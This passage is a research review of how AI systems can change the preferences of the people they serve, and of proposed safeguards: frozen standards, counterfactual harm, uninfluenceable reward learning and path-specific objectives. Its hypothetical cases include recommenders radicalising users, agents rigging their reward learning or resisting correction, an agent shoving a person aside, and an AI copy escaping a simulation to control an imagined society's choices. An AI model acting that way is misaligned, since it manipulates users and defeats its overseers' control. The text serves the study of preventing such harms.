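The AI gains nothing from Derek's new dislike of poetry because his later preferences don't affect the score, so it has no instrumental control incentive on his preferences. But the only way to give him what he first wanted also changes him. Every optimal policy therefore influences him, which counts as an influence incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition. Leaving later preferences out of the score removes the AI's reward for changing people but doesn't prevent it from changing them.

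In a second case from their appendix, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and so drinks two.

| Once the situation has settled | Daily score by Charlie's first preferences | Daily score by his preferences at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | −1 | −1 |
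| Made anxious | **0** | −5 |

The AI gains a point a day by making Charlie anxious, and Charlie ends up four points a day worse off by his own current standard. Carroll and colleagues admit that the case is somewhat implausible. It is also a weaker objection to frozen standards in general than Derek's case. Charlie never agreed to become anxious, and before the change he might well have refused if someone had shown him his whole life as an anxious person. Derek explicitly accepts the risk of unhappiness as part of his ambition, so he might still choose to become a poet after seeing that future.

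Derek would be better off if the AI based each new plan on his preferences at the time of planning. It would still push him into poetry, but it would stop encouraging him once he hated it. But if Bob became a conspiracy theorist for some unrelated reason, the same AI would switch to serving his new preferences and keep him that way.

### Choosing the date and the people

The choice of starting moment can determine how an AI behaves from then on. Diana, the woman with the AI personal trainer, does not want nudges to exercise when she is tired, but wants them when she is energized. In Carroll and colleagues' results, an AI using initial reward never nudges her if it starts while she is tired and always nudges her if it starts while she is energized, even if the two starting moments are only a few hours apart.

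Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that people's preferences are unsteady. Hunger changes how people weigh risks and delays. In a well-known experiment, more people favoured a medical treatment when researchers described its results as survival rates than when they described the same results as death rates. A record of someone's preferences at a fixed time therefore also reflects their mood and the wording of the question. Kanwal and Tran distinguish passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A designer who relies on preferences recorded at a single moment may treat a passing want as a lasting commitment.

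Still, designers have a better reason for their choice of date than the residents of the airport town had. Residents in 1990 and in 2020 could each define "harmful" by reference to themselves, and the two choices seemed equally arbitrary. A system, however, cannot have tampered with anyone's values before it existed, so the day before its launch is a sensible date even if people's values that day were not otherwise special. This reason gets weaker with each new system, because by the day before the second one starts, people may have spent years under the influence of the first.

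Sometimes the person chooses the date. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. They leave open which request it should follow. The earlier Alice has a claim that the earlier Bob lacks, because she foresaw this change and asked the assistant to resist it. But if the assistant could never release her from that request, she would be held to the diet even after her doctor told her it was pointless.

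The designers also have to decide whose values to freeze. Hibbard fixes the set *D* at time *m*, so the agent gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please. But people born later count only as far as those already in *D* care about them. Like a hen bred blind, they have no earlier self whose values the agent could use. Hibbard suggests the members of *D* could decide by consensus, at each step, who else counts as human and should join *D*.

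When the judges come from a later time, some members of *D* may have died by then. Hibbard sets their ratings to 0 instead of leaving them out of the average. If nine people give ratings of 0.8 and a tenth gives 0.2, the tenth person's death lowers the average from 0.74 to 0.72, so the agent gains nothing from that death.

### Updating a frozen standard

Hibbard wants the standard to be updated over time. He accepts that this is risky, but thinks it more dangerous for a powerful system to serve values that people no longer hold. His agent therefore relearns people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. This can go wrong in two ways. If the agent learns what its actions are worth from a record in which outcomes are always judged by people's latest values, it may learn that changing people raises its score. If it plans as though today's values will always be the standard, it has a reason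 to block the next update, because an agent with different values would choose actions that are worse by today's standard. Everitt and colleagues also count such resistance as tampering. One of their hypothetical agents, still learning whether to gather rocks or diamonds, changes its reward function and avoids correction.

Hibbard's way out is to keep updating and to filter the agent's actions. For each past action, the agent takes the stretch of history that followed and compares two ratings of it:

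> gain = rating by people after the action − rating by people just before the action

Both groups judge the same events, so a positive gain means people have become easier to please. Under the strictest version of the filter, an action is worth 0 if the gain is positive at any later time. A looser version uses the average gain over time, and another gives more weight to later times. The agent learns from this record to avoid actions that make people easier to please.

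The filter would catch the humanoids' surgery on the would-be assassin, but also a friend's correction of a false rumour about a vaccine, because the person then feels better about having had the vaccine. Hibbard expects advanced AI to improve education and reduce poverty, which he names as major causes of changes in human values. If educated people rated their new lives more highly than their earlier selves would have, the strictest filter would give teaching them a value of 0. The filter would also let through an action that only made people more discontented, because it measures whether approval rises, which is a poor guide to whether a change was good. Hibbard warns that his whole proposal is complex and likely to contain errors.

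Kanwal and Tran give up the frozen standard altogether. They expect AI to change people's preferences and propose five constraints on how it does so. One of them, reflective endorsement, requires that people at the end, judging by the preferences they have then, are not too dissatisfied with what happened. On its own this would permit Bob's conversion, since the converted Bob is content. Another constraint limits how far and how fast preferences may move:

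> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Δ<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ *B* and Δ<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ δ<sub>max</sub> at every step

Here Δ<sub>*t*</sub> is the distance at step *t* between the preferences expected with the AI and those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. *B* is the total budget for influence, and δ<sub>max</sub> is the largest distance allowed at any single step.

The sum counts a shift again at every step it lasts, so it penalizes a lasting change more than a brief one of the same size. With a budget of 1, a shift of 0.5 that lasts two steps adds up to 1 and is allowed, but a shift of 0.02 that lasts a hundred steps adds up to 2 and is not. The budget could therefore rule out a small but permanent lesson while allowing a brief infatuation.

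A third constraint from Kanwal and Tran comes closer to distinguishing the friend from the surgeon. It would forbid an AI from making people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences, but let it correct errors when the evidence is reliable. That rules out Bob's conspiracy theories and favours correcting the rumour about the vaccine. It does not cover cases where a person's tastes or values change without any false belief, as when a drug makes illness bearable. Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch, without experiments, and leave the sizes of the limits, the baseline and the measure of distance for others to settle.

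## Judging harm by people as they would have been without the system

People would change their minds even if the system did nothing. A standard of harm based on their views at one date ignores those changes, while a standard that follows their current views gives the system a reason to change them. A compromise is to judge harm by the views people would have held if the system had not acted. By definition, the system cannot alter these counterfactual views, but someone still has to work out what they would have been.

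### Better or worse off than otherwise

Philosophers already define harm by a comparison of this kind. Under the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula that a machine could use.

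They begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. A harsh treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% of patients survive, so survival rates alone give a system no basis for choosing between the treatments. Doctors prefer the mild one, because the harsh one kills some patients who would have recovered without it.

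To measure this, Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under some default action:

> *h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*y′*</sub> *P*(*Y<sub>ā</sub>* = *y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

Here *a* is the action, *x* is the context (such as the patient's medical history), and *y* is the outcome. The default action is *ā*, and *y′* is an outcome it might have produced. *U* is the user's utility function, which scores outcomes by their preferences. Harm is the probability-weighted average of how much better the default's outcome would have been than the actual one, counting 0 whenever it would have been no better. The formula for benefit swaps the two utilities.

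Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. Half of the patients would have recovered anyway, and the harsh treatment kills a fifth of them, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The mild treatment's expected harm is 0. But the harsh treatment saves more of the patients who would have died, with an expected benefit of 0.4 against 0.3. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, and Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that brings an equal extra benefit. To make the agent more careful, they have it subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected utility. With λ = 1, the mild treatment scores 0.8 and the harsh one 0.7.

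They also used the method to choose drug doses, with a model of patients' responses learned from randomized trials. Choosing doses by their average effect led to needlessly harmful ones. The harm-averse method found doses that were significantly less harmful and equally effective.

Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an investor has put in $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant could remove all the risk by cancelling the investment and returning the $80. But if returns follow a bell curve, the investor would have done better without the assistant about 58% of the time. A trade that added $10 to every possible return would harm nobody, even though it would leave the risk unchanged.

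The default can be something other than inaction. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when judging a medicine, and standard care when judging whether a doctor was negligent. An action can be harmless compared with one default and harmful compared with another.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe together

No patient can both take a treatment and go without it, so a trial can't directly measure how many patients the treatment harms. A trial of the harsh treatment would show that 50% of patients survive without it and 80% survive with it. Those rates are consistent with the treatment harming anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. If it killed only people who would have died anyway, it would harm nobody. The figure of 10% assumes that the treatment kills patients who would have survived without it as often as those who would have died. That assumption comes from a model of how the treatment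 works, not from the survival rates.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, encounter the same problem when training systems to avoid harming individuals. In their opening example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Always choosing surgery gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half the time surgery is worse for the patient than medication would have been. Using surgery only at the first step lowers the total to 29 and the rate of harm to a quarter.

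Estimating that rate from real data requires assuming a correlation between how well a patient would do under each option. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average, and outcomes under each option follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Surgery then leaves about 36% of patients worse off if the correlation is 0, and about 13% if it is 0.9. The same data fit both correlations, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range.

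Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that outsiders who observe an AI's behaviour can only put bounds on the counterfactual harm it expects to cause, even if it predicts the effects of its decisions correctly.

### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Some difficulties would remain even with perfect knowledge. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct a case in which comparing treatments two at a time produces a circular ranking. They assign utilities from 1 (worst) to 6 (best) to six outcomes for a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill.

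| Treatment | Possible results (utility) |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off and the rest worse off, depending on which patients would have had which results. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A hospital that switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment, so the two switches together harm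 most patients.

The circle arises because this rule counts how many patients a treatment harms but not how much it harms them, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. The formula of Richens and colleagues includes the amount of harm, and if the default stays the same throughout, it gives each treatment a single score, so no circle can form. Suppose each patient's results under the different treatments are independent. Measured against no treatment, the expected harm is then about 0.83 for strong antibiotics and 0.69 for weak ones. All three options have the same expected utility, 3.5, and the default never counts as harmful, so a harm-averse agent would leave the patient untreated. If strong antibiotics were the default, the same agent would prescribe them. The ranking therefore depends on which default the designers choose.

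Sawant and Stensrud propose dropping the comparison between lives. Under their alternative, interventionist harm, a treatment is harmful if patients' expected utility is lower with it than with standard care. Ordinary trials can measure this, and it always produces a consistent ranking. But it rates the mild treatment and the harsh one the same, since both save 80%.

The ranking also depends heavily on the utilities. If death is worth 0, the three infections 3, 4 and 5, and the two recoveries 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. Lowering the strongly resistant infection to 1 and raising the other two infections to 5 and 8 reverses the ranking. Sawant and Stensrud say that changing the utilities can produce any ranking of the three treatments, even if the outcomes stay in the same order from worst to best. So both definitions need a utility function, and an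 optimizer that can change what patients mind can change that function.

### Which Bob compares the two worlds

The formula uses the same *U* to evaluate what happened and what would have happened. This works when the action does not change the user's preferences. But when an AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, there are two possible utility functions, Bob's with the change and Bob's without it, and the definition does not specify which one to use.

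The table uses the two Bobs' scores from the earlier example. It compares one step after Bob's conversion, when the AI shows him another conspiracy theory, with the same step in a world where the AI had always done nothing.

| Who judges | World without the AI's influence | World with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Bob judges his own world | 10 | 100 | benefit of 90 |
| The unconverted Bob judges both | 10 | −100 | harm of 110 |
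| The converted Bob judges both | −100 | 100 | benefit of 200 |

If the description of each outcome included Bob's state of mind, the formula could count the conversion itself as good or bad. But which it is would still depend on a utility function, and the two Bobs would disagree about the conversion too.

Judging harm by the unconverted Bob gives the verdict most people would want. The same standard applies to the drug that stops villagers from minding that the well has made them ill. An undrugged villager would rate the drugged life no higher than ordinary illness, so the drug brings no benefit, while purifying the well does. But the drug also does no harm, leaving aside any medical care that contented villagers fail to seek, because they would have been ill without it. An optimizer told only to do no harm could therefore hand it out, so the instruction must also require benefit, as judged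 by the undrugged villager.

### Letting preferences drift on their own

Carroll and colleagues build this judge into the DR-MDP, their model of a person whose preferences an AI can change. Their inaction baseline is a policy, π<sub>noop</sub>, of doing nothing at every step. The natural reward evolution is the set of probabilities for the cognitive states the person would then pass through:

> *P*(θ<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>, …, θ<sub>*H*−1</sub> | π<sub>noop</sub>)

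Influence is any departure from these probabilities. The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without influence:

> *U*<sub>NS</sub> = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> *P*(θ<sub>*t*</sub> = θ | π<sub>noop</sub>) · *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

This greatly reduces lock-in. When Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, he would return to his original views after one step if left alone, so the converted Bob judges only that first step. The best plan over ten steps is to show him one last conspiracy theory and then stop, which scores 190 points. Doing nothing throughout scores −10, so the AI still has an incentive to delay his recovery, but only by one step.

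Averaging over possible Bobs can also go wrong. Suppose Bob would have had a 40% chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist by some later step without the AI. Showing him theories at that step scores 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20, and doing nothing scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. The AI therefore does best by showing him the theories, even though he would probably have rejected them. This result depends on treating points from different versions of Bob as comparable.

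Carroll and colleagues point out that the objective can still favour harmful influence. Derek, the reluctant poet, would have kept his ambition if the AI had done nothing, so the AI still does best by pushing him into poetry. Likewise, a reader who never saw clickbait would still trust the system, so the objective does not count the actual reader's disappointment.

Using this objective also means giving up on helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. An AI assistant would judge harm by Vasanti's new view of abuse only if she would have reached that view without the assistant. If she needed its help, it would keep using her earlier view.

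Two stricter rules use the same baseline. One lets each version of the person judge the present moment, but allows only policies that leave the natural evolution exactly as it was. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this makes doing nothing the only best policy. The other, which they call ParetoUD, allows the AI to influence a person only if no possible version of that person would rate the result below inaction. This avoids choosing between the two Bobs, because either can reject the policy. But it rules out the exercise nudges that Diana is later glad of, because the tired Diana objects. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

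### Learning a goal without steering it

So far the AI has known what each version of the person wants. An AI that has to find out could influence the answer, for instance by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study this using the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 points if banking is the right goal, and being a doctor is worth 1 point if medicine is.

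They call a learning process uninfluenceable if it works by discovering facts about the world. Formally, the probability of each reward function *R* after a full history *h* of actions and observations must have the form

> *P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> *P*(*R* | μ) · *P*(μ | *h*),

where μ ranges over the ways the world might be. The agent's actions can reveal which μ is true, but they have no effect on which *R* goes with it. An unriggable process meets a weaker condition: the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Whether the child's question meets either condition depends on what the child knows about the parents.

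| What the child believes beforehand | Type of process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The choice of parent can change the answer, but the child cannot predict how |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child chooses the career by choosing the parent |

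With a riggable process, an agent may even accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right, the child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father, even though asking her is worse by the standards of both careers.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent cannot expect in advance that learning a fact will move its beliefs in a particular direction. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to receive the opposite goal, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the chance of ending up with the goal "White wins" is one half either way. The agent will still swap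 goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, as long as it can draw on a large enough set of possible worlds. But the equivalent process may be strange. When the parents answer independently, for example, and both would answer "banker", the constructed process sets the goal to one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which nobody would recommend to a child. Uninfluenceability guarantees that the agent is learning about something, but not that it is learning about what its designers had in mind.

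Armstrong and colleagues can use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose people tell an agent to maximize whatever reward function somebody will write and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write that reward function itself. If they instead specify the one somebody would have written "if we had not turned you on", forging the note doesn't help the agent, because the forgery isn't evidence of what that person would have written.

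A test of the construction used a small grid world, where an agent could visit either parent, pick up money or pick up a stethoscope, losing 0.1 points per turn. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. The ordinary agent learned never to ask. It therefore still gave banking a 50% chance of being the right career, so it took the money and expected a score of 4.9. The counterfactual agent's goal was set by what the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. It fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9, while the ordinary agent scored −0.1 by the same standard.

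Protecting the goal this way does not protect the people who set it. If the note in the envelope would have said "maximize smiles", an agent that learns this goal faithfully still has a reason to drug people into smiling. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the system is running is almost certain to be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

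### Imagined judges

What someone writes in a hurry may be a poor guide even if no AI has influenced it. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, relies on more thoughtful judges. An AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, as far as those wishes agreed. These judges are still counterfactual people, but with an idealized history rather than the one they would have had without the AI.

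Carroll and colleagues class this as a privileged reward, meaning that everything is judged by one chosen set of preferences. They see nothing wrong with that if the preferences are well chosen, but somebody has to choose them, and people may never be able to reach the ideal state. Idealized people might also disagree, as Koons argued about moral reactions. Judging by idealized preferences also doesn't remove the AI's reason to change people. If the ideal Derek still wanted to be a poet, whatever he had to give up, the AI would still push the actual Derek into poetry.

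In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues suggest that when present-day people cannot judge an outcome themselves, they should defer to people whom the system has not influenced. Those people would need to be told about the outcome, and whoever chose what to tell them would have some influence over their verdict. The AI could instead predict the verdict without consulting anyone, but its designers would then need it to report the prediction honestly, which is the problem in the paper's example of the diamond in a guarded vault.

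Demski describes how an AI might corrupt even an imaginary society. Suppose an AI is trying to do what an ideal society would decide after long deliberation. It cannot simulate that society in full, so it reasons about what the society would do. The society's members work out that they are in a thought experiment meant to guide real-world decisions. To understand the real world better, they build a simulation of it, which contains an exact copy of the AI. Suppose also that the copy could break out of the simulation and take control of the society's decisions.

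The copy does whatever the AI does, although no signal passes from the real world to the imaginary one. If the AI decides to break out, it can infer that the copy does too, and that the society then endorses whatever values the copy chooses. The AI would choose the values that are easiest to satisfy.

Designers could try to ensure that the ideal society builds no such copies, but Demski does not want safety to depend on what people do. Demski would prefer the AI to ignore any effect its choice has on its estimate of its own goal, and to act as if it could influence only the real world. This resembles causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its actions cause, not what they are evidence of. Demski warns that the picture is probably too neat. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that removing the system from the imagined history may not be enough if that history contains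 copies of it.

### Which system to leave out

It is also hard to define what a person's history without the system would be. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is difficult in practice to say what doing nothing would mean, and advise more caution about influence in the cases where this is most difficult. If a system stops responding after people have started using it, their history still differs from one in which it never existed.

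Suppose the well-being of a companion chatbot's user would be 8 if they had never used it, is 5 while they depend on it, and would fall to 2 if it stopped. Each day's conversation leaves the user 3 points better off than if the chatbot stopped that day, but 3 points worse off than if they had never started. If we measure harm each morning only against stopping that day, a system that makes people dependent will appear helpful on every day after the first.

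Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, separate absence from idleness by giving their model a rule for how the world develops when nobody deploys the agent. The rule starts from the contemporary state, which is the state of the world when the agent becomes available. The baseline value is the total value people can expect from then on, with later value counting for less:

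> *V*<sub>∅</sub> = E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*</sup> *r*(*S*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)]

Here *S*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the state of the world after step *t* + 1 without the agent, *r* is its value by the designer's preferences, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. An agent that does worse than *V*<sub>∅</sub> is detrimental, but a robot that breaks a vase is no catastrophe. To measure degree, Marklund and colleagues add an orthogonal value, *V*<sub>⊥</sub>, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance *V* is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

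> *V* ≤ *V*<sub>∅</sub> − η(*V*<sub>∅</sub> − *V*<sub>⊥</sub>).

In the grid-world illustration, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state people have already reached, and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. An agent that froze the world as it was would lose almost half of the baseline value, even though nothing got worse. Comparing the world only with its starting state would show no loss. But the model holds the designer's preferences fixed, so it does not settle who should judge when the agent changes what people want.

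The contemporary state includes the effects of every earlier system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of people would accept constant monitoring at work if AI had never existed, and that ten successive assistants each raise the figure by 5 points. Together they raise it to 70%, yet a rule that allows 5-point shifts from the contemporary state would permit all ten.

The comparison also runs into trouble when several systems operate at once. Suppose two recommenders both show Bob conspiracy theories, and either would be enough to convert him. If one were removed, the other would still convert him, so by Carroll and colleagues' definition neither has influenced him. The natural-shifts objective would then score each recommender's actions by the converted Bob's preferences, giving each an incentive to keep showing him the theories. Richens and colleagues report that the standard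 objections to the counterfactual comparative account match known puzzles about what counts as a cause, and argue that a formal causal analysis can resolve them. Here the designers could get a better answer by asking what Bob would have been like without either recommender, but they would first have to decide which systems to remove together.

Removing all AI would cover both the ten assistants and the two recommenders. It might be possible to guess reasonably well what someone who first used a chatbot at fifty would have been like without AI. Someone who has talked to chatbots since learning to read might have had different schooling, friends and work without them, and a child whose parents met through a recommender would not have been born. Even when the guess is good, the person without AI is not always the better judge. If a chatbot helped a man recognize that he was depressed and seek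 treatment, the person he would have been without it might still see no point in treatment, and he would have little reason to let that person decide whether the chatbot had harmed him.

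## Removing the incentive to change people

If harm is judged from the standpoint of people as they were, or as they would have been, designers have to decide which version of a person is the right judge. They could instead try to build a system that gains nothing by changing people, without specifying which beliefs or preferences people should have.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this approach for "delicate" states, which are parts of the world that are both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easy to damage deliberately). A person's political beliefs are one example.

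### Subtle, manipulable and stable

A state can be subtle for several reasons. It may be wrong for a company to rank its users' political beliefs at all, or designers may not trust themselves to describe the right ranking. A penalty for tampering with the reward program is useless if the agent can rewrite the program that applies the penalty. The law may forbid a reward, as when rewarding a trading system for moving a share price would amount to market manipulation. Designers may also want a division of labour, as when judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

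Removing an agent's incentive to change a delicate state protects that state only if it is also stable, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and face influences that pull in many directions. One harmful accident can show that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

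### Cutting the path through the person

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on someone's mind only if a causal path runs from its action through that mind to its score. A path-specific objective scores each action as though that path did not exist. It works in four steps:

1. The designers divide the world into the delicate state, *Z*, and everything else, *S*.
2. In the model that the agent uses for scoring, they delete the arrows that lead to *Z* from the agent's present and future actions and from *S*. They have to cut both, or the agent could reach the person through the person's surroundings.
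3. They choose a default action, *ā*, and predict how *Z* would develop after it.
4. For each possible action *a*, the agent works out how *S* would respond if *Z* followed that prediction, and adds up the reward.

The result, apart from a constant, is

> score of *a* = *U*<sub>π, *a*, *Z<sub>ā</sub>*</sub>

where *U* is the total reward, π is the policy the agent expects to follow later, and *Z<sub>ā</sub>* is the course the delicate state would take after the default action.

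Suppose the optimizer at the contaminated well loses a point for each villager who would report harm, and its designers treat how much villagers mind being ill as delicate. The default is to do nothing, which would leave the villagers minding, so the optimizer has to count complaints as if they still minded after taking the drug that stops them from minding. The drug now scores −205 instead of −5. Immunity still scores −10, which makes it the best option, although the reference-human standard ruled it out.

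The result depends on what the designers include in *Z*. If they added the villagers' susceptibility to the contaminant, immunity would score −210 and the optimizer would purify the well. If they added health, even clean water would count as no benefit, and the optimizer would do nothing. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

The idea had appeared before in narrower forms. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor (2016) formalized a suggestion by the AI researcher Chris Olah that an agent maximize its reward signal while ignoring any effect on the source code that computes the signal. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) proposed a recommender that chooses posts by predicting what users would click on if their opinions had stayed the same. Farquhar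 and colleagues show that frozen preference models and uninfluenceable learning also fit their own framework.

### Choosing what to fill in

Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to choose the values of *Z*. The table applies them, with invented numbers, to a news app and a reader whose interest in politics is now 30 on a scale of 100.

| Method | How designers choose the value | Interest filled in for six months ahead | What they need |
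|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate a trusted policy, such as random recommendations | 36 | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | Apply a rule for how the state usually changes, such as one point every two months | 33 | Knowledge of how the state tends to change |
| Fixed state | Keep the present value | 30 | A record of the state, and little expected change |

Path-specific objectives still need anchors. A fixed state is the same anchor as a frozen set of preferences, and a policy baseline relies on a counterfactual person. The requirements on these anchors are weaker, though, because the values filled in only have to be independent of what the agent does and need not be good for the reader. If the designers kept updating the state baseline from the app's own readers, the app could shift the baseline by changing the readers, and the incentive to change them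 would return.

Designers also cannot measure most of these scores by experiment, because no trial can make the rest of the world respond to one action while the reader's mind responds to another. Farquhar and colleagues note that this rules out directly measuring any effect that takes more than one step, so designers need a simulator or extra assumptions.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way is slow, and a person is blocking the short way, which runs beside a river. The agent can push the person into the water.

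| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Earns 1 and finishes | Earns 1 and finishes |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Earns 10 and finishes |
| Barge | Earns 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed, scoring every plan as if the person will stay on the path. Barging and then taking the short way therefore scores 0, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

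A penalty of 11 for barging would also have stopped the ordinary agent, since 10 − 11 is less than 1. But designers can penalize only harms they have thought of and can measure, and a change in someone's politics is harder to anticipate and measure than a shove into a river.

The path-specific agent still responds to the person's actual position. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes barged by accident. With the penalty included, it averaged 0.9, while the ordinary agent averaged −1.

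A drawback of this flexibility is that the agent has no more reason to pull people out of rivers than to push them in. The example includes no way to rescue the person, but if it did, the agent would gain nothing from a rescue, because it would only change the delicate state.

### Influence without a motive

An agent with no motive to change people may still change them as a side effect. A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* gives an example. A website suggests five posts in a row and is designed to get as many clicks as possible, but a user who doesn't click leaves. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on a cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post, but anyone who clicks on that first panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

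The table gives the expected number of clicks. In the last row, the example is changed so that the first panda post is more attractive than a cat post.

| Plan | Actual expected clicks | Expected clicks if opinions stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | **0.97** |
| Five panda posts, 40% for the first | **2.00** | 0.66 |
| Five panda posts, 55% for the first | **2.75** | **1.16** |

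In the original example, an ordinary agent shows pandas and a path-specific agent shows cats. With the more attractive panda post, both show pandas, and 55% of users become devoted to them. The users change even though the path-specific agent counts no gain from their devotion.

A fondness for pandas is harmless, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the posts a user finds most interesting might also radicalize them. In their simulation of a recommender, even random recommendations shifted users' preferences. The side effect can also be unavoidable, as it was for Derek, the reluctant poet.

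### Two predictions that fit the same data

Armstrong and Gorman point out that manipulation can persist even when designers have cut the path. In their example, a mobile game matches new players against stronger opponents with expensive weapons, so that the losers blame their equipment and buy those weapons. The designers treat a player's ranking of the weapons as delicate and hold it at its original value.

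Suppose the player at first believes, correctly, that a cheap longsword and a flashy, expensive sword are equally good. If the system holds that belief fixed, it predicts that the player will buy the longsword whichever opponent it chooses. It therefore gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

Suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. Losing to an expert with a mace raises the player's opinion of maces, but it also teaches the player how to use one, and the designers have not treated that knowledge as delicate. The system therefore has to predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace but still ranking the weapons equally. Its data may contain no such player, because everyone who watched the mace in use also changed their ranking. In that case, the data fit both a model that predicts this player will buy the longsword and a model that predicts the mace. A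 system with the second model will keep promoting the mace as if the designers had not cut the path.

More data might include a few players who learned to use the mace without changing their ranking, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of every player on the artist.

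A member of Carey's team agreed in the comments that an agent may influence something it has no incentive to control. The team had started to say "instrumental control incentive" to make that distinction clearer. Armstrong replied that this was more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the player on purpose.

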